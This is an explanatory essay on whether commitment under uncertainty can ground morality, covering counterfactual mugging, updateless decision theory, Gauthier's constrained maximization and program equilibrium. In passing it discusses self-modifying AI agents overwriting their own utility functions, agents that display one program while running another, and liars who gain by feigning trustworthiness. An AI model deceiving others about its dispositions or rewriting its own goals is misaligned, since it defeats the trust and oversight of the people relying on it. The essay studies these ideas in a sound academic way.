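# Whether rational self-modification under uncertainty can ground morality, and whether intelligent agents would converge on it

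## The question and the argument in outline

Philosophers have long asked whether morality can rest on rational self-interest. One family of answers starts from uncertainty. An agent that does not yet know its situation often does best by deciding in advance how to act, and if it does not yet know who it will be, it may choose a rule that is fair to everyone. Some writers go further and expect any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever it wants, to reason its way to the same rule and so behave morally.

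*The Hour I First Believed*, an essay Scott Alexander presents as April Fools' Day speculation, tells a version of a story about a rich person and a poor person, each of whom might have been the other. The poor person tells the rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that decision, the poor person had resolved to give the other charity if made rich, but only if the other would have done the same. The question is whether the rich person will now give.

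Sympathy and reputation aside, does a rich person have a reason, from self-interest alone, to give money to a poor person who will never be able to return the favour? The argument for yes is that someone who did not yet know which of the two they would be would have wanted both to be givers. The objection is that the rich person seems to lose money and get nothing back. Alexander admits that he glosses over some complications, including whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts, and whether the poor person really resolved to be a giver before finding out who was poor.

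### Before and after the facts are in

Some arithmetic helps here. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to an agent, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each weighted by its probability. Suppose the gift costs the rich person 2 units of utility and brings the poor person 10, because the same money does more for someone who has little. A person with an even chance of being either one, in a world where whoever is rich gives, can expect

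½ × (−2) + ½ × 10 = 4

units more than in a world where nobody gives. Once that person learns that they are the rich one, giving is worth −2 to them and that is all it is worth.

One of the two sums evaluates an act, handing over the money, and the other evaluates a policy, "give if rich, accept if poor". A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. The giving policy is better ex ante (before the agent learns which situation it is in), but one of the acts it requires is a plain loss ex post (after the agent has learned this).

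*The Invisible Nation* (Alexander 2014) gives a starker example. Eleven people know that a runaway trolley will threaten them later in the day. Ten will be on the main track and one on a side track, but nobody knows yet who will be where. The driver can divert the trolley from the ten to the one. If she does, each person has about a 91% chance of living (10 in 11), and if she does not, about 9%. Before they learn their positions, all eleven would therefore sign a pact requiring her to divert. Afterward, the person on the side track would be better off if the pact were broken.

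### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The sum for the gift had an assumption in it, which was that both people follow the giving policy. Call them Ann and Ben, and go back to the time when neither knows who will be rich. If Ann is a giver and Ben is not, she loses 2 half the time and gains nothing the other half, so she expects −1. If Ben is a giver and Ann is not, she gains 10 half the time and never pays, so she expects 5. With Ann's expected utility first in each cell:

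| | Ben gives if rich | Ben keeps if rich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann gives if rich | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| Ann keeps if rich | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ann does better as a keeper whatever Ben's policy is. She gets 5 instead of 4 if he isn't a keeper, and 0 instead of −1 if he is. The same is true for Ben. So when each looks after their own prospects, they each end up with 0 when they could each have had 4.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual version, two robbers sit in separate cells, and each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when its four payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect (confess, or keep the money) against someone who cooperates, R the reward when both cooperate,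 P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. For Ann and Ben the order is 5 > 4 > 0 > −1. Ordinary exchange has the same structure. If two people each prefer the other's cap, both gain by swapping, but each would gain more by taking the other's cap and keeping their own. The philosopher David Gauthier, among others, thought we could learn something important about the nature of morality from the dilemma, since both players do better when each acts for the other's benefit than when neither does.

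So ignorance alone does not make it in Ann's interest to give. It leads her to want a world in which both she and Ben are givers, but she has reason to become one herself only if Ben's policy depends on hers. A contract that binds both of them would create that dependence, and so would an ability to read each other's intentions, which the poor person in Alexander's story claims to have.

A third possible tie is that Ben reasons almost exactly as Ann does. Whether this counts depends on the theory of choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the option whose effects have the highest expected utility, so Ann keeps, because she cannot affect what Ben decides. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so Ann gives, because her giving is strong evidence that Ben gives too.

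### Binding oneself, and not knowing who one is

An agent that likes a policy ex ante but expects to dislike it ex post has a reason to commit itself in advance. It can change the situation it will face, as when someone gives a friend their car keys before the first drink. It can also change itself, as when someone trains themselves never to drive after drinking, until they no longer consider it. This second method is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own dispositions, decision procedure or goals. People do a little of this through habit. Alexander also has in mind artificial agents that can rewrite their own programming, which could presumably do much more.

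It matters whether an agent changes how she makes decisions or what her goals are. Ann might make herself someone who gives when rich because she sticks to policies that looked good beforehand, or she might make herself care about Ben. She gives in both cases, but only in the second has she acquired a new goal.

The remaining idea is the veil of ignorance, which restricts what choosers know about themselves so that they cannot favour their own position. A child who cuts a cake before learning which slice will be hers is behind a thin veil. John Rawls's is much thicker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties who choose principles of justice know nothing of their personal characteristics, their conceptions of the good, or their social and historical circumstances, but they know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences.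 John Harsanyi had his chooser rank societies as if equally likely to be any of their members. Ann's calculation uses the two-person case of this, with even odds.

There is a difference between the trolley and the gift that the arithmetic does not bring out. The eleven people really don't know where they will be standing, and they could really sign something. The rich person, as far as anyone can tell, never had a moment of choosing before being anyone in particular. For that case the argument needs a pre-birth standpoint, the imagined position of an agent that chooses a policy before knowing which individual it will be. (Some writers try to do without it. Marcus Arvan, in *Derivation of Morality from Prudence*, works from an ignorance that people do have, about what their own future selves will want, and argues for a contract between present and future selves.)

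### The six steps

With these pieces the argument runs as follows.

1. Under uncertainty it pays an agent to fix a policy and bind itself to it. The best policy ex ante sometimes requires an act that the agent would rather skip ex post, so a good intention may not be enough.
2. This holds also for uncertainty about who one will be. Whether one is born rich or poor is one more unknown, like one's place on the tracks.
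3. The policy that an agent would choose from there is cooperative or impartial. An agent that cannot tell whom a rule will favour has no way of tilting the rule towards itself.
4. The agent still has reason to follow the policy once it knows who it is. The rich person, who now knows everything, should give.
5. Other intelligent agents reason likewise, so they converge.
6. What they converge on is morality.

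The "or" in the third step joins two different policies. A cooperative policy benefits those who can do something for each other, while an impartial one takes everybody into account, including people who have nothing to offer and whom the strong could safely ignore. The two policies coincide for Ann and Ben because their positions are symmetrical before the money falls, but they may differ for agents who already know that they are the strong ones.

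How much the argument depends on the fourth step can also vary. If the rich person really did bind themselves beforehand and the binding held, they will give, and it hardly matters whether they have a reason to at that moment. But if they only see that they *would have* bound themselves had they existed in time, only a reason to give now can hold them to it, so the argument depends on whether they have one.

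A person can consistently accept part of the list without accepting the rest. They can think that the eleven should sign their pact, but that nobody was ever in a position to sign one before birth. They can also accept everything about a single agent and doubt that agents with other powers and aims would reach the same conclusion.

### What "grounding" and "convergence" could mean

The claim that this argument grounds morality could mean any of three things. The least demanding is that the argument produces moral behaviour. If agents bind themselves to give when they are rich, the poor get fed, and for many purposes that is enough. But an efficient tax office could achieve the same result without explaining why giving is right.

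A more ambitious claim is that the argument gives everyone a reason to be moral. For this to be true, the argument must give a reason even to the rich person who already has the money, knows the facts, and asks why they should be moral. It must also give one to people who could live comfortably without anyone's cooperation.

The last claim is that it makes moral claims true. For example, "the rich ought to give" is true because agents in the right position would agree to it. Alexander seems to be aiming for something like this in *The Invisible Nation*, which he describes as an attempt to ground morality. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, disagree about whether to maximize the total or the average. Alexander points out that they can't settle this on utilitarian grounds, because the answer determines what those grounds are. He suggests that utilitarianism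 rests on a contract, and that they should settle the dispute by asking what people would sign.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. A shopkeeper may have an excellent reason to pay off the local gangster, but that does not make the payment a duty. It could also be true that the rich ought to give, even though a rich person who cares about nobody might find no reason of their own to do it.

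Convergence means that agents with different starting points come to share something, which might be behaviour, goals or moral beliefs. A short forum post, *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?*, gives an example of shared behaviour with different goals behind it. Two imaginary AI systems both decline to occupy a large number of star systems. One expects to gain from holding back, perhaps through a bargain with aliens who may have got there earlier. The other values the alien civilisations that would otherwise never have emerged. It would be hard to tell the two systems apart from their behaviour alone.

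Trade can lead agents to act together while their goals stay different, and it relies on that difference. In a stylized example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, each person can spend resources on something only they value or on something everybody values. If each spends alone, they all choose the private good and get 1 unit of utility each. If they agree to fund the shared good together, each gets 1,000. People whose values had fully converged would not need the agreement, because they would all fund the shared good without it.

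Agreement in moral belief is a separate matter, and it can also arise in more than one way. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes a game in which participants try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out what a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. If they succeed, they agree about what such beings would say. The essay distinguishes this from the first-order verdict that the thing in question is good.

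Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a deeper convergence. In the first of his six possibilities, most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer, and civilisations that last long enough tend to discover them. Shared beliefs would then lead to shared goals, and so to shared behaviour. Dai explicitly excludes the case in which most intelligent beings merge their preferences through a grand "acausal" bargain, in which agents never communicate and can only reason about what the others would accept. He is concerned with what one should value, and he treats cooperation and compromise as a separate sense of morality.

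## Why an agent facing uncertainty would bind itself

In the first of the six steps, an uncertain agent chooses a policy and binds itself to it. An example with one agent and one coin is enough to show why it might. Discussions often start from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory began.

### A coin, a predictor and $100

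Omega is an imaginary being that predicts people's decisions reliably and never lies. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks Ann for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays Ann $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. One day Omega turns up, explains all this to Ann, tells her the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

If Ann is someone who pays, her expected gain before the toss is

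½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and if she is someone who refuses, it is $0. But the coin did land tails. She will never see the $10,000, and paying now costs her $100 and changes nothing else. (The gift from rich to poor has the same shape, with birth in place of the coin, hence the title of a blog post, *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018).)

Omega also creates the connection that was missing between Ann's policy and Ben's, because what it does if the coin lands heads depends on what Ann would do if it landed tails.

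If Ann had heard about the game before the toss, she could have made a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused Omega. On tails she would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and she would pay. Nesov mentions this option but rules it out, because in his version Ann first hears of the game after the toss. Hardly anyone denies that Ann should bind herself if she gets the chance, but people disagree about whether she should pay if she never had that chance.

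### What three kinds of agent do

Suppose Ann is not bound, and the coin has landed tails. If she follows causal decision theory, she refuses to pay because the effect would be a loss of $100. If she follows evidential decision theory, she also refuses, because she already knows how the coin landed and so paying can't be a sign that she will receive $10,000. Yet the day before, under either theory, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. The forum's wiki entry, *updateless decision theory*, classes this as dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's goals stay the same but it no longer wants to carry out the plan it would have made earlier.

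An updateless agent pays. Wei Dai (2009) first described this kind of agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagining it as a program that takes in everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns a decision. In Omega's game, the program's response to a request for $100 affects the outcome whichever way the coin lands. On tails, Omega asks for the money and the program decides whether to pay. On heads, Omega's prediction depends on what the program would have returned on tails. If the agent starts with $100 and the program returns "pay", the agent ends up with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, which averages $5,050. If the program returns "refuse", the agent has $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, the same figure as before.

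The agent still gives each half of that sum a weight of ½ after it has heard that the coin landed tails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule like this. On observing o, the agent takes the action a that maximizes

E_p(u | π(o) = a)

where u is utility, π is the agent's policy, and p is the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything. An ordinary agent would first update p on o, which in Ann's case means setting the probability of heads to zero.

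Omega doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If it is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy whenever

½ × $10,000 × (2q − 1) > ½ × $100

so whenever q is above 50.5%. With stakes this lopsided, a slight ability to read people is enough.

### Rewriting oneself beforehand

An agent that can rewrite its own program can bind itself to a commitment without a third party to enforce it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a causal agent that is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent leaves its program unchanged, both defect and it gets 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copy is made, the copy inherits the change and the agent gets 2. So an agent following causal decision theory would rewrite itself,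 and would then no longer follow that theory. The same holds for Omega's game if the agent rewrites itself before the toss. The rewrite *causes* Omega to predict that the agent will pay, so it is worth $4,950 even to an agent that cares only about effects.

The best rewrite depends on what the agent expects to encounter. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. If the next visitor is No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a payer expects (1 − p) × $4,950 and a refuser expects p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about a third. Another commenter replied that when Omega is standing in front of you, No-mega is very unlikely. That's a fair point about Nesov's case, but an agent that binds itself before anyone has turned up has to guess p.

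The policies that result are not especially kind, so if binding oneself is to lead to morality, some later step will have to supply it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a researcher can release a virus that will cost an AI system and the researcher $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that has bound itself to refuse never faces the threat. Demski and colleagues point out that commitment can also make an agent's own threats credible, for instance a promise to retaliate when retaliating hurts both sides. One commenter imagined Omega explaining that on heads it might have given away the secret of building friendly AI, but that the coin landed tails and it would now like Ann to murder fifteen people.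 If the prize on heads is large enough, the calculation favors binding herself to comply, whatever she has to do on tails.

### Changing a policy and changing a goal

Ann could become someone who pays Omega by changing either her policy or her goals. Either change would get her the $10,000 on heads, but if she came to like giving Omega money, she would also give it money when no coin was involved.

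Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when an agent would want to change its own policy or utility function. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. They judge the agent's performance by the utility function it started with, and three kinds of agent perform very differently by that measure.

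| Agent | Judges the future by | Takes into account that a rewrite will change its later choices? | Attitude to rewriting itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | makes no difference | wants to |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | no | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | yes | makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess program that gets utility from winning and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the number 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because every situation is then worth the maximum to it, so no other policy can do better. After that, it has no reason to play chess well. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using the bug and leaving it alone, so it may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it predicts that its rewritten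 self would stop trying to win, which is a loss by its current utility function.

The theorem for realistic agents is that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later rewrites itself into will choose actions that are just as good by the *original* utility function. This covers only situations the agent gets into, so a later policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that never come up. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, say, but it has nothing to gain from changing what it wants. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly tautological that such an agent does well by its original utility function, since that is what it maximizes, but the theorem also shows that its later versions will keep doing well by that function.

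The proof doesn't rule out Ann's rewrite, because it assumes that what an agent perceives never depends on how it has modified itself. Omega breaks this assumption, since whether Ann gets $10,000 depends on how she has modified herself. When somebody can read an agent's mind, changing its goals might even serve its old goals, for instance in a bargain. But if Ann can change just her policy towards Omega, she gets the same $4,950 and keeps her old goals for everything else. So a selfish agent doesn't need to become less selfish to bind itself to give. Of the three things that "grounding morality" could mean, this achieves at most the first, moral behaviour.

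All of these agents choose without error. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) gave the same sort of agent a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a slightly wrong discount factor γ (a number below 1 by which it multiplies the value of an outcome for each step of delay). In these three cases, the ability to self-modify does no extra damage, because the agent still does what it judges best, its judgment is nearly correct, and it sees no reason to make itself worse.

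The trouble comes from a fourth fault, when the agent settles for actions that fall short of the best by some small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss is

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

where the second term is all the value there is to lose. Discounting seems to be the reason. A loss that lies t − 1 steps ahead counts today for only γ^(t−1) of its size, so an agent that shrugs off a loss of ε today can let through a much larger one later. Take ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The bound starts at 0.01, grows by about 11% a step, and after 66 steps reaches its ceiling of 10, at which point the agent may be achieving nothing it originally cared about. An error of 0.01 in the utility function costs at most 0.2, however long the agent runs.

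These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decline like this. Still, people also settle for less than the best action, and an agent that does so can't assume that its later changes to itself will preserve the commitments it makes today.

### Decision rules that last

Demski and colleagues ask what an agent would leave unchanged in its successors, including its own later self. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because agents that follow it rewrite themselves when they expect to meet predictors. Updateless decision theory should tile, because an agent that follows it already does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to, so it should have nothing to gain from a commitment.

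They prove a version of this for a "fair" world, where an agent's prospects depend on how it behaves and never on how it thinks. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behavior without it. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so an updateless agent that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles everything in one huge computation has no later self that it needs to trust. A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, and its choices can then leave it worse off than necessary. Suppose someone offers an agent a red and a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and offers the buttons again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red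 both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues do have a theorem for agents that decide one situation at a time, but it takes stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one response, the agent's separate choices must not conflict as they do in the button example, and the agent must know how good its best future choice will be without knowing which choice that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches.

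The utility function u in these proofs can be anything. The proofs show that a way of making decisions lasts, and an updateless thief would presumably remain updateless and keep stealing.

### What binding cannot reach

So far Ann has been able to bind herself before Omega makes its prediction. Suppose instead that Omega tosses the coin and makes its prediction at eleven o'clock, and that Ann learns about the game at noon but doesn't know how the coin landed. Should she bind herself to pay?

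If she is a causal decision theorist, she should not. The prediction is in the past and she can't affect it. Binding herself now means losing $100 with probability ½ and gaining nothing, which is worth −$50. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she should, because the fact that she binds herself at noon is strong evidence that Omega predicted it at eleven. At one o'clock she learns that the coin landed tails, and from then on the evidential version of Ann sees no point in it either. This is what each agent thinks being a payer is worth:

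| Ann first hears of the game | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before the toss and the prediction | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| after both, result unknown to her | −$50 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| after both, knowing it was tails | −$100 | −$100 | +$4,950 |

The evidential agent, then, has reason to bind herself only as far as she is still uncertain, and the causal agent only if she can also still influence the prediction.

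Soares and Fallenstein make the general claim that a causal agent that rewrites itself at time t will become an agent that does whatever looked best, by causal reasoning, at t. The new agent does well in every problem with a predictor that begins after t, but still does badly in those that began earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the causal agent rewrites itself if it gets the chance before the copying, but declines if its first chance comes just afterwards, because by then it regards the copy as somebody else whose choice it can't affect.

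Soares and Fallenstein also give a nastier variant of the virus case, in which the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from a copy of its original program. The agent can bind itself before the researcher decides whether to threaten it. If it did, the researcher would foresee this from the old program and not threaten it. But a causal agent believes it cannot affect the old program or the prediction made from it. If the threat comes anyway, being free to give in will save it $50 million. So it refuses to bind itself, and by their calculation it might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from binding it.

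This limit will matter a great deal for morality. A rich person may wonder at thirty whether to become someone who gives. By then they already know they are rich, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. They can still bind themselves over what they don't know, such as whether they will stay rich. That uncertainty might be a good reason to buy insurance or support a welfare state, but the reason weakens as their fortune becomes more secure.

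### Does anyone need to bind themselves?

The updateless agent has the same number in every row. Its defenders conclude that binding was never essential and that Ann should simply pay. One commenter under Nesov's post asks us to imagine that Omega had instead told Ann that the coin landed heads, and that she would have got $10,000 if it hadn't predicted she would refuse to pay on tails. Ann would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. The commenter concludes that she should want to be that sort of person, and that anyone who wants this had better pay when the situation arises.

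Soares and Fallenstein add an argument about what agents can do. An agent that chooses a policy can always pick the policy of responding to each observation in the ordinary way, so it can do anything an ordinary agent can. The reverse isn't true. When the two differ, therefore, the agent that chooses policies comes out ahead. (Choosing policies is not enough for the case of the old program. For that, the agent must also treat its decision as settling what every copy of its program does, and Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalize this.)

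A symmetrical version of the mugging makes refusing look worse. Omega asks Ann for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Ann gains $9,900 if she is someone who pays and nothing if she is someone who refuses. In the original game, however, the Ann who has to pay gets nothing back. Someone who thinks she should keep her $100 there can still favor paying in the symmetrical game, as long as they can find a separate reason for it.

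The weak point in this argument is the step from "it is good to be a payer" to "it is rational to pay". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects that step in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes a close relative of updateless decision theory. In one of his cases, you face two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds a million dollars if a predictor expected you to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. You can see what is in them, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second. Schwarz thinks taking both is rational, though he accepts that nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1,000 and nearly everyone who doesn't leaves with a million. In his view, a world can reward people for making irrational choices without making those choices rational.

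A case from the philosopher Will MacAskill is a harder test. In the version in the forum essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, you must take one of two boxes. The right one will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one is empty if Omega predicted that you would take it, and otherwise contains a bomb. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times and is long dead. You see a bomb in the left box. Judged in advance, the policy of taking the left box even on seeing a bomb saves hours of cleaning at a minute risk of burning to death, and most people accept worse risks when they drive to work. So the updateless agent takes the left box and burns, which many philosophers consider a refutation of updatelessness.

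The essay's answer is to stop calling this decision theory. People should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and then keep that commitment out of loyalty to their past selves. On this account, paying Omega or taking the bomb may well be irrational when the moment comes, and the commitment is a way of making yourself do it anyway.

This is easier to believe, but if paying isn't rational at the time, a person who never made the commitment has no reason to pay. According to the essay, it is tautological that everyone should make the commitment today, which seems right for games that haven't started. But if Ann already knows she has lost a toss, committing today means agreeing to lose $100 for nothing. If she followed causal or evidential decision theory and chose her commitments carefully, she would exclude that toss. The essay's reply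 is that nobody in the past has predicted people closely enough for the difference to matter. That may deal with the middle row of the table, where the problem was an old prediction, but it doesn't help someone in the bottom row, who already knows the outcome.

Even someone who accepts the updateless view has to decide which earlier point of view to reason from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the ½ in the calculation comes from, since the coin has already landed. It comes from one of Ann's many earlier points of view. If she goes back too far, she will be relying on beliefs she held before she knew much. According to *policy selection solves most problems*, the agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it gets the critical information, which takes careful timing. In practice, someone has to decide which information is critical.

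Demski and colleagues give an example in which the coin is biased, nobody knows by how much, and Omega shows you some practice tosses first. You stand to lose $10 or win $100. If Omega's prediction concerns only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance that Omega asks you for money is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what you would do after all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. This suggests that an updateless agent sets information aside only if somebody else's behaviour depends on what it would have done without that information, and otherwise acts on what it knows.

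## Gauthier's case for a cooperative disposition

Ann benefited from being someone who pays Omega because Omega could predict what she would do and acted on that prediction. People also predict what others will do, though less reliably, and use those predictions to decide whom to trust. David Gauthier built a moral theory on this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His agents know who they are, how strong they are and what they want, because his theory doesn't need a veil of ignorance. He assumes for the sake of argument that they don't care about each other.

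David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two neighbours who grow corn. One field is ripe today and the other will be ripe tomorrow, and each farmer needs the other's help with the harvest. But the farmer who gets help today will have no reason to return it tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. Both know when each field will ripen, but they have no way to trust each other.

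Suppose the help does come on the first day. On the second day a causal agent stays at home, because helping takes effort and yesterday's harvest is already in the barn. An evidential agent stays at home too, since nothing it does now is evidence about yesterday. Thomas Hobbes attributed this attitude to a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts how Gauthier starts from Hobbes's disagreement with the Foole and then compares two kinds of agent.

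A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer keeps her side of a fair and mutually beneficial agreement when she expects the others to keep theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. She won't help a neighbour she expects to cheat her. But on the second day she helps, even if nobody would ever hear about it if she didn't. Someone who keeps agreements only to protect her reputation is a straightforward maximizer who thinks ahead. The constrained maximizer has changed her policy but not her goals, and she cares no more about her neighbour's corn than she did before.

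Some game theorists have thought it contradictory to call a player rational if she cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The economist Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks this criticism is mistaken. On his reading, the payoffs represent what a player would prefer if she alone decided the outcome. He treats what she should do when someone else is also deciding as a separate question, to which Gauthier is entitled to give an unusual answer.

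### When constraint pays

Gauthier asks which disposition a rational agent would choose for herself. The payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma can be scaled so that a player gets 0 for cooperating with a cheat, a when neither player cooperates, b when both do, and 1 for cheating a cooperator, with 0 < a < b < 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers among the people Ann might meet, p the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one into cooperating and then cheats her.

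| Ann meets | If Ann is constrained, she gets | If Ann is straightforward, she gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a constrained maximizer (chance r) | b with chance p, otherwise a | 1 with chance q, otherwise a |
| a straightforward maximizer (chance 1 − r) | 0 with chance q, otherwise a | a |

Her expected payoffs are therefore

constrained: a + rp(b − a) − (1 − r)qa

straightforward: a + rq(1 − a)

Either way she starts from a. As a constrained maximizer she gains b − a each time she finds one of her own kind, and loses a each time a cheat takes her in. As a straightforward maximizer she gains 1 − a each time she takes somebody in. Being constrained is better if rp(b − a) − (1 − r)qa is greater than rq(1 − a), and dividing through by rq(b − a) turns this into

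p/q > (1 − a)/(b − a) + (1 − r)a / (r(b − a))

The first term on the right measures the temptation to cheat. It is always more than 1, because cheating yields more than cooperating. So constrained maximizers must always recognize each other more often than cheats fool them. The second term measures the damage cheats do, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

With a = 1/3, b = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so p must be more than three times q. If only one person in ten is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q. If nine in ten are, p need only be a little over twice q. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. The gift game between Ann and Ben had payoffs of 5, 4, 0 and −1, which become 1, 5/6, 1/6 and 0 on the new scale. With half the population constrained, p would then need to exceed only one and a half times q, because cooperating yields nearly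 as much as cheating.

If a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, as before, and p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, being constrained is the better disposition when r is above 2/7, or about 29%. If people tend to take up whichever disposition is doing better, a population that starts with 40% constrained maximizers will gain more of them, and one that starts with 20% will lose those it has. This can happen even if the people in the two populations are equally intelligent and want the same things.

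Gauthier knew this. Sugden quotes him as conceding that it would not be advantageous to be a constrained maximizer “in a world of Fooles”, and as claiming that a community where most people keep fair agreements will sustain itself. If such a community does sustain itself, agents who start out among trustworthy people have a reason to stay trustworthy, but this gives no reason to expect agents who start out among cheats to converge on cooperative behaviour.

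Gauthier also takes r as given, since each agent chooses her disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that this covers only a single rational actor joining a population that just follows rules. If everyone chooses at once, r results from their choices, so nobody can know it beforehand. Each agent might prefer to be constrained if enough others were, but she has to guess whether they will be.

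Franssen also adds to the model the possibility that one constrained maximizer recognizes another who fails to recognize her, so that she cooperates and gets nothing for it. Gauthier's calculations exclude this possibility, since in them two constrained maximizers either both cooperate or neither does.

### How well people can read each other

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, p would be 1 and q would be 0, and being constrained would be an advantage as long as there was at least one other constrained maximizer to meet. If nobody could see anyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would recognize each other no more often than cheats fooled them, and being constrained would never be an advantage. Gauthier thinks people are in between, or "translucent". This seems true, since people often predict each other successfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that firms and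 countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public.

But the argument needs particular amounts of translucency, and nobody has measured them. Sugden sees a weakness in the argument here, because Gauthier wanted a result about perfectly rational actors in an abstract game but had to add informal guesses about how well real people read each other and how many are already constrained to reach a practical conclusion.

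The model also gives everybody the same q, although some people are much better liars than others. With p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and r = 1/2 again, and with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, a constrained maximizer expects 0.45 and an ordinary cheat 0.40, so most people should be constrained. But a gifted cheat who fools constrained maximizers 60% of the time expects about 0.53. Anyone who can fool them more than 35% of the time does better as a straightforward maximizer who pretends to be constrained.

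Gauthier rightly thought that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at spotting frauds, but frauds have just as good a reason to get better at deceiving them, and the model doesn't determine who wins. As it stands, his argument gives most people a reason to be trustworthy, but it also gives the best liars a reason not to be.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can come much closer to transparency than people can. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described program equilibrium. Each player in a game submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it moves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get b. If one of them submits anything else, that player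 faces defection and gets a at best. So neither has a reason to switch, and they cooperate in a game they play only once, with no contract and no reputation to protect.

This achieves what Gauthier wanted without an unusual theory of rationality. The players are straightforward maximizers who pick the program that will earn them the most, and then the program runs. It can't fool anyone as long as the text the other program reads is the text that runs. An agent that could display one program and run another would bring back the problem of the gifted liar.

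Cooperation is still not guaranteed. If both players hand in programs that always defect, neither can do better by switching, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will also defect against one that differs by a comma, even if both players had the same idea.

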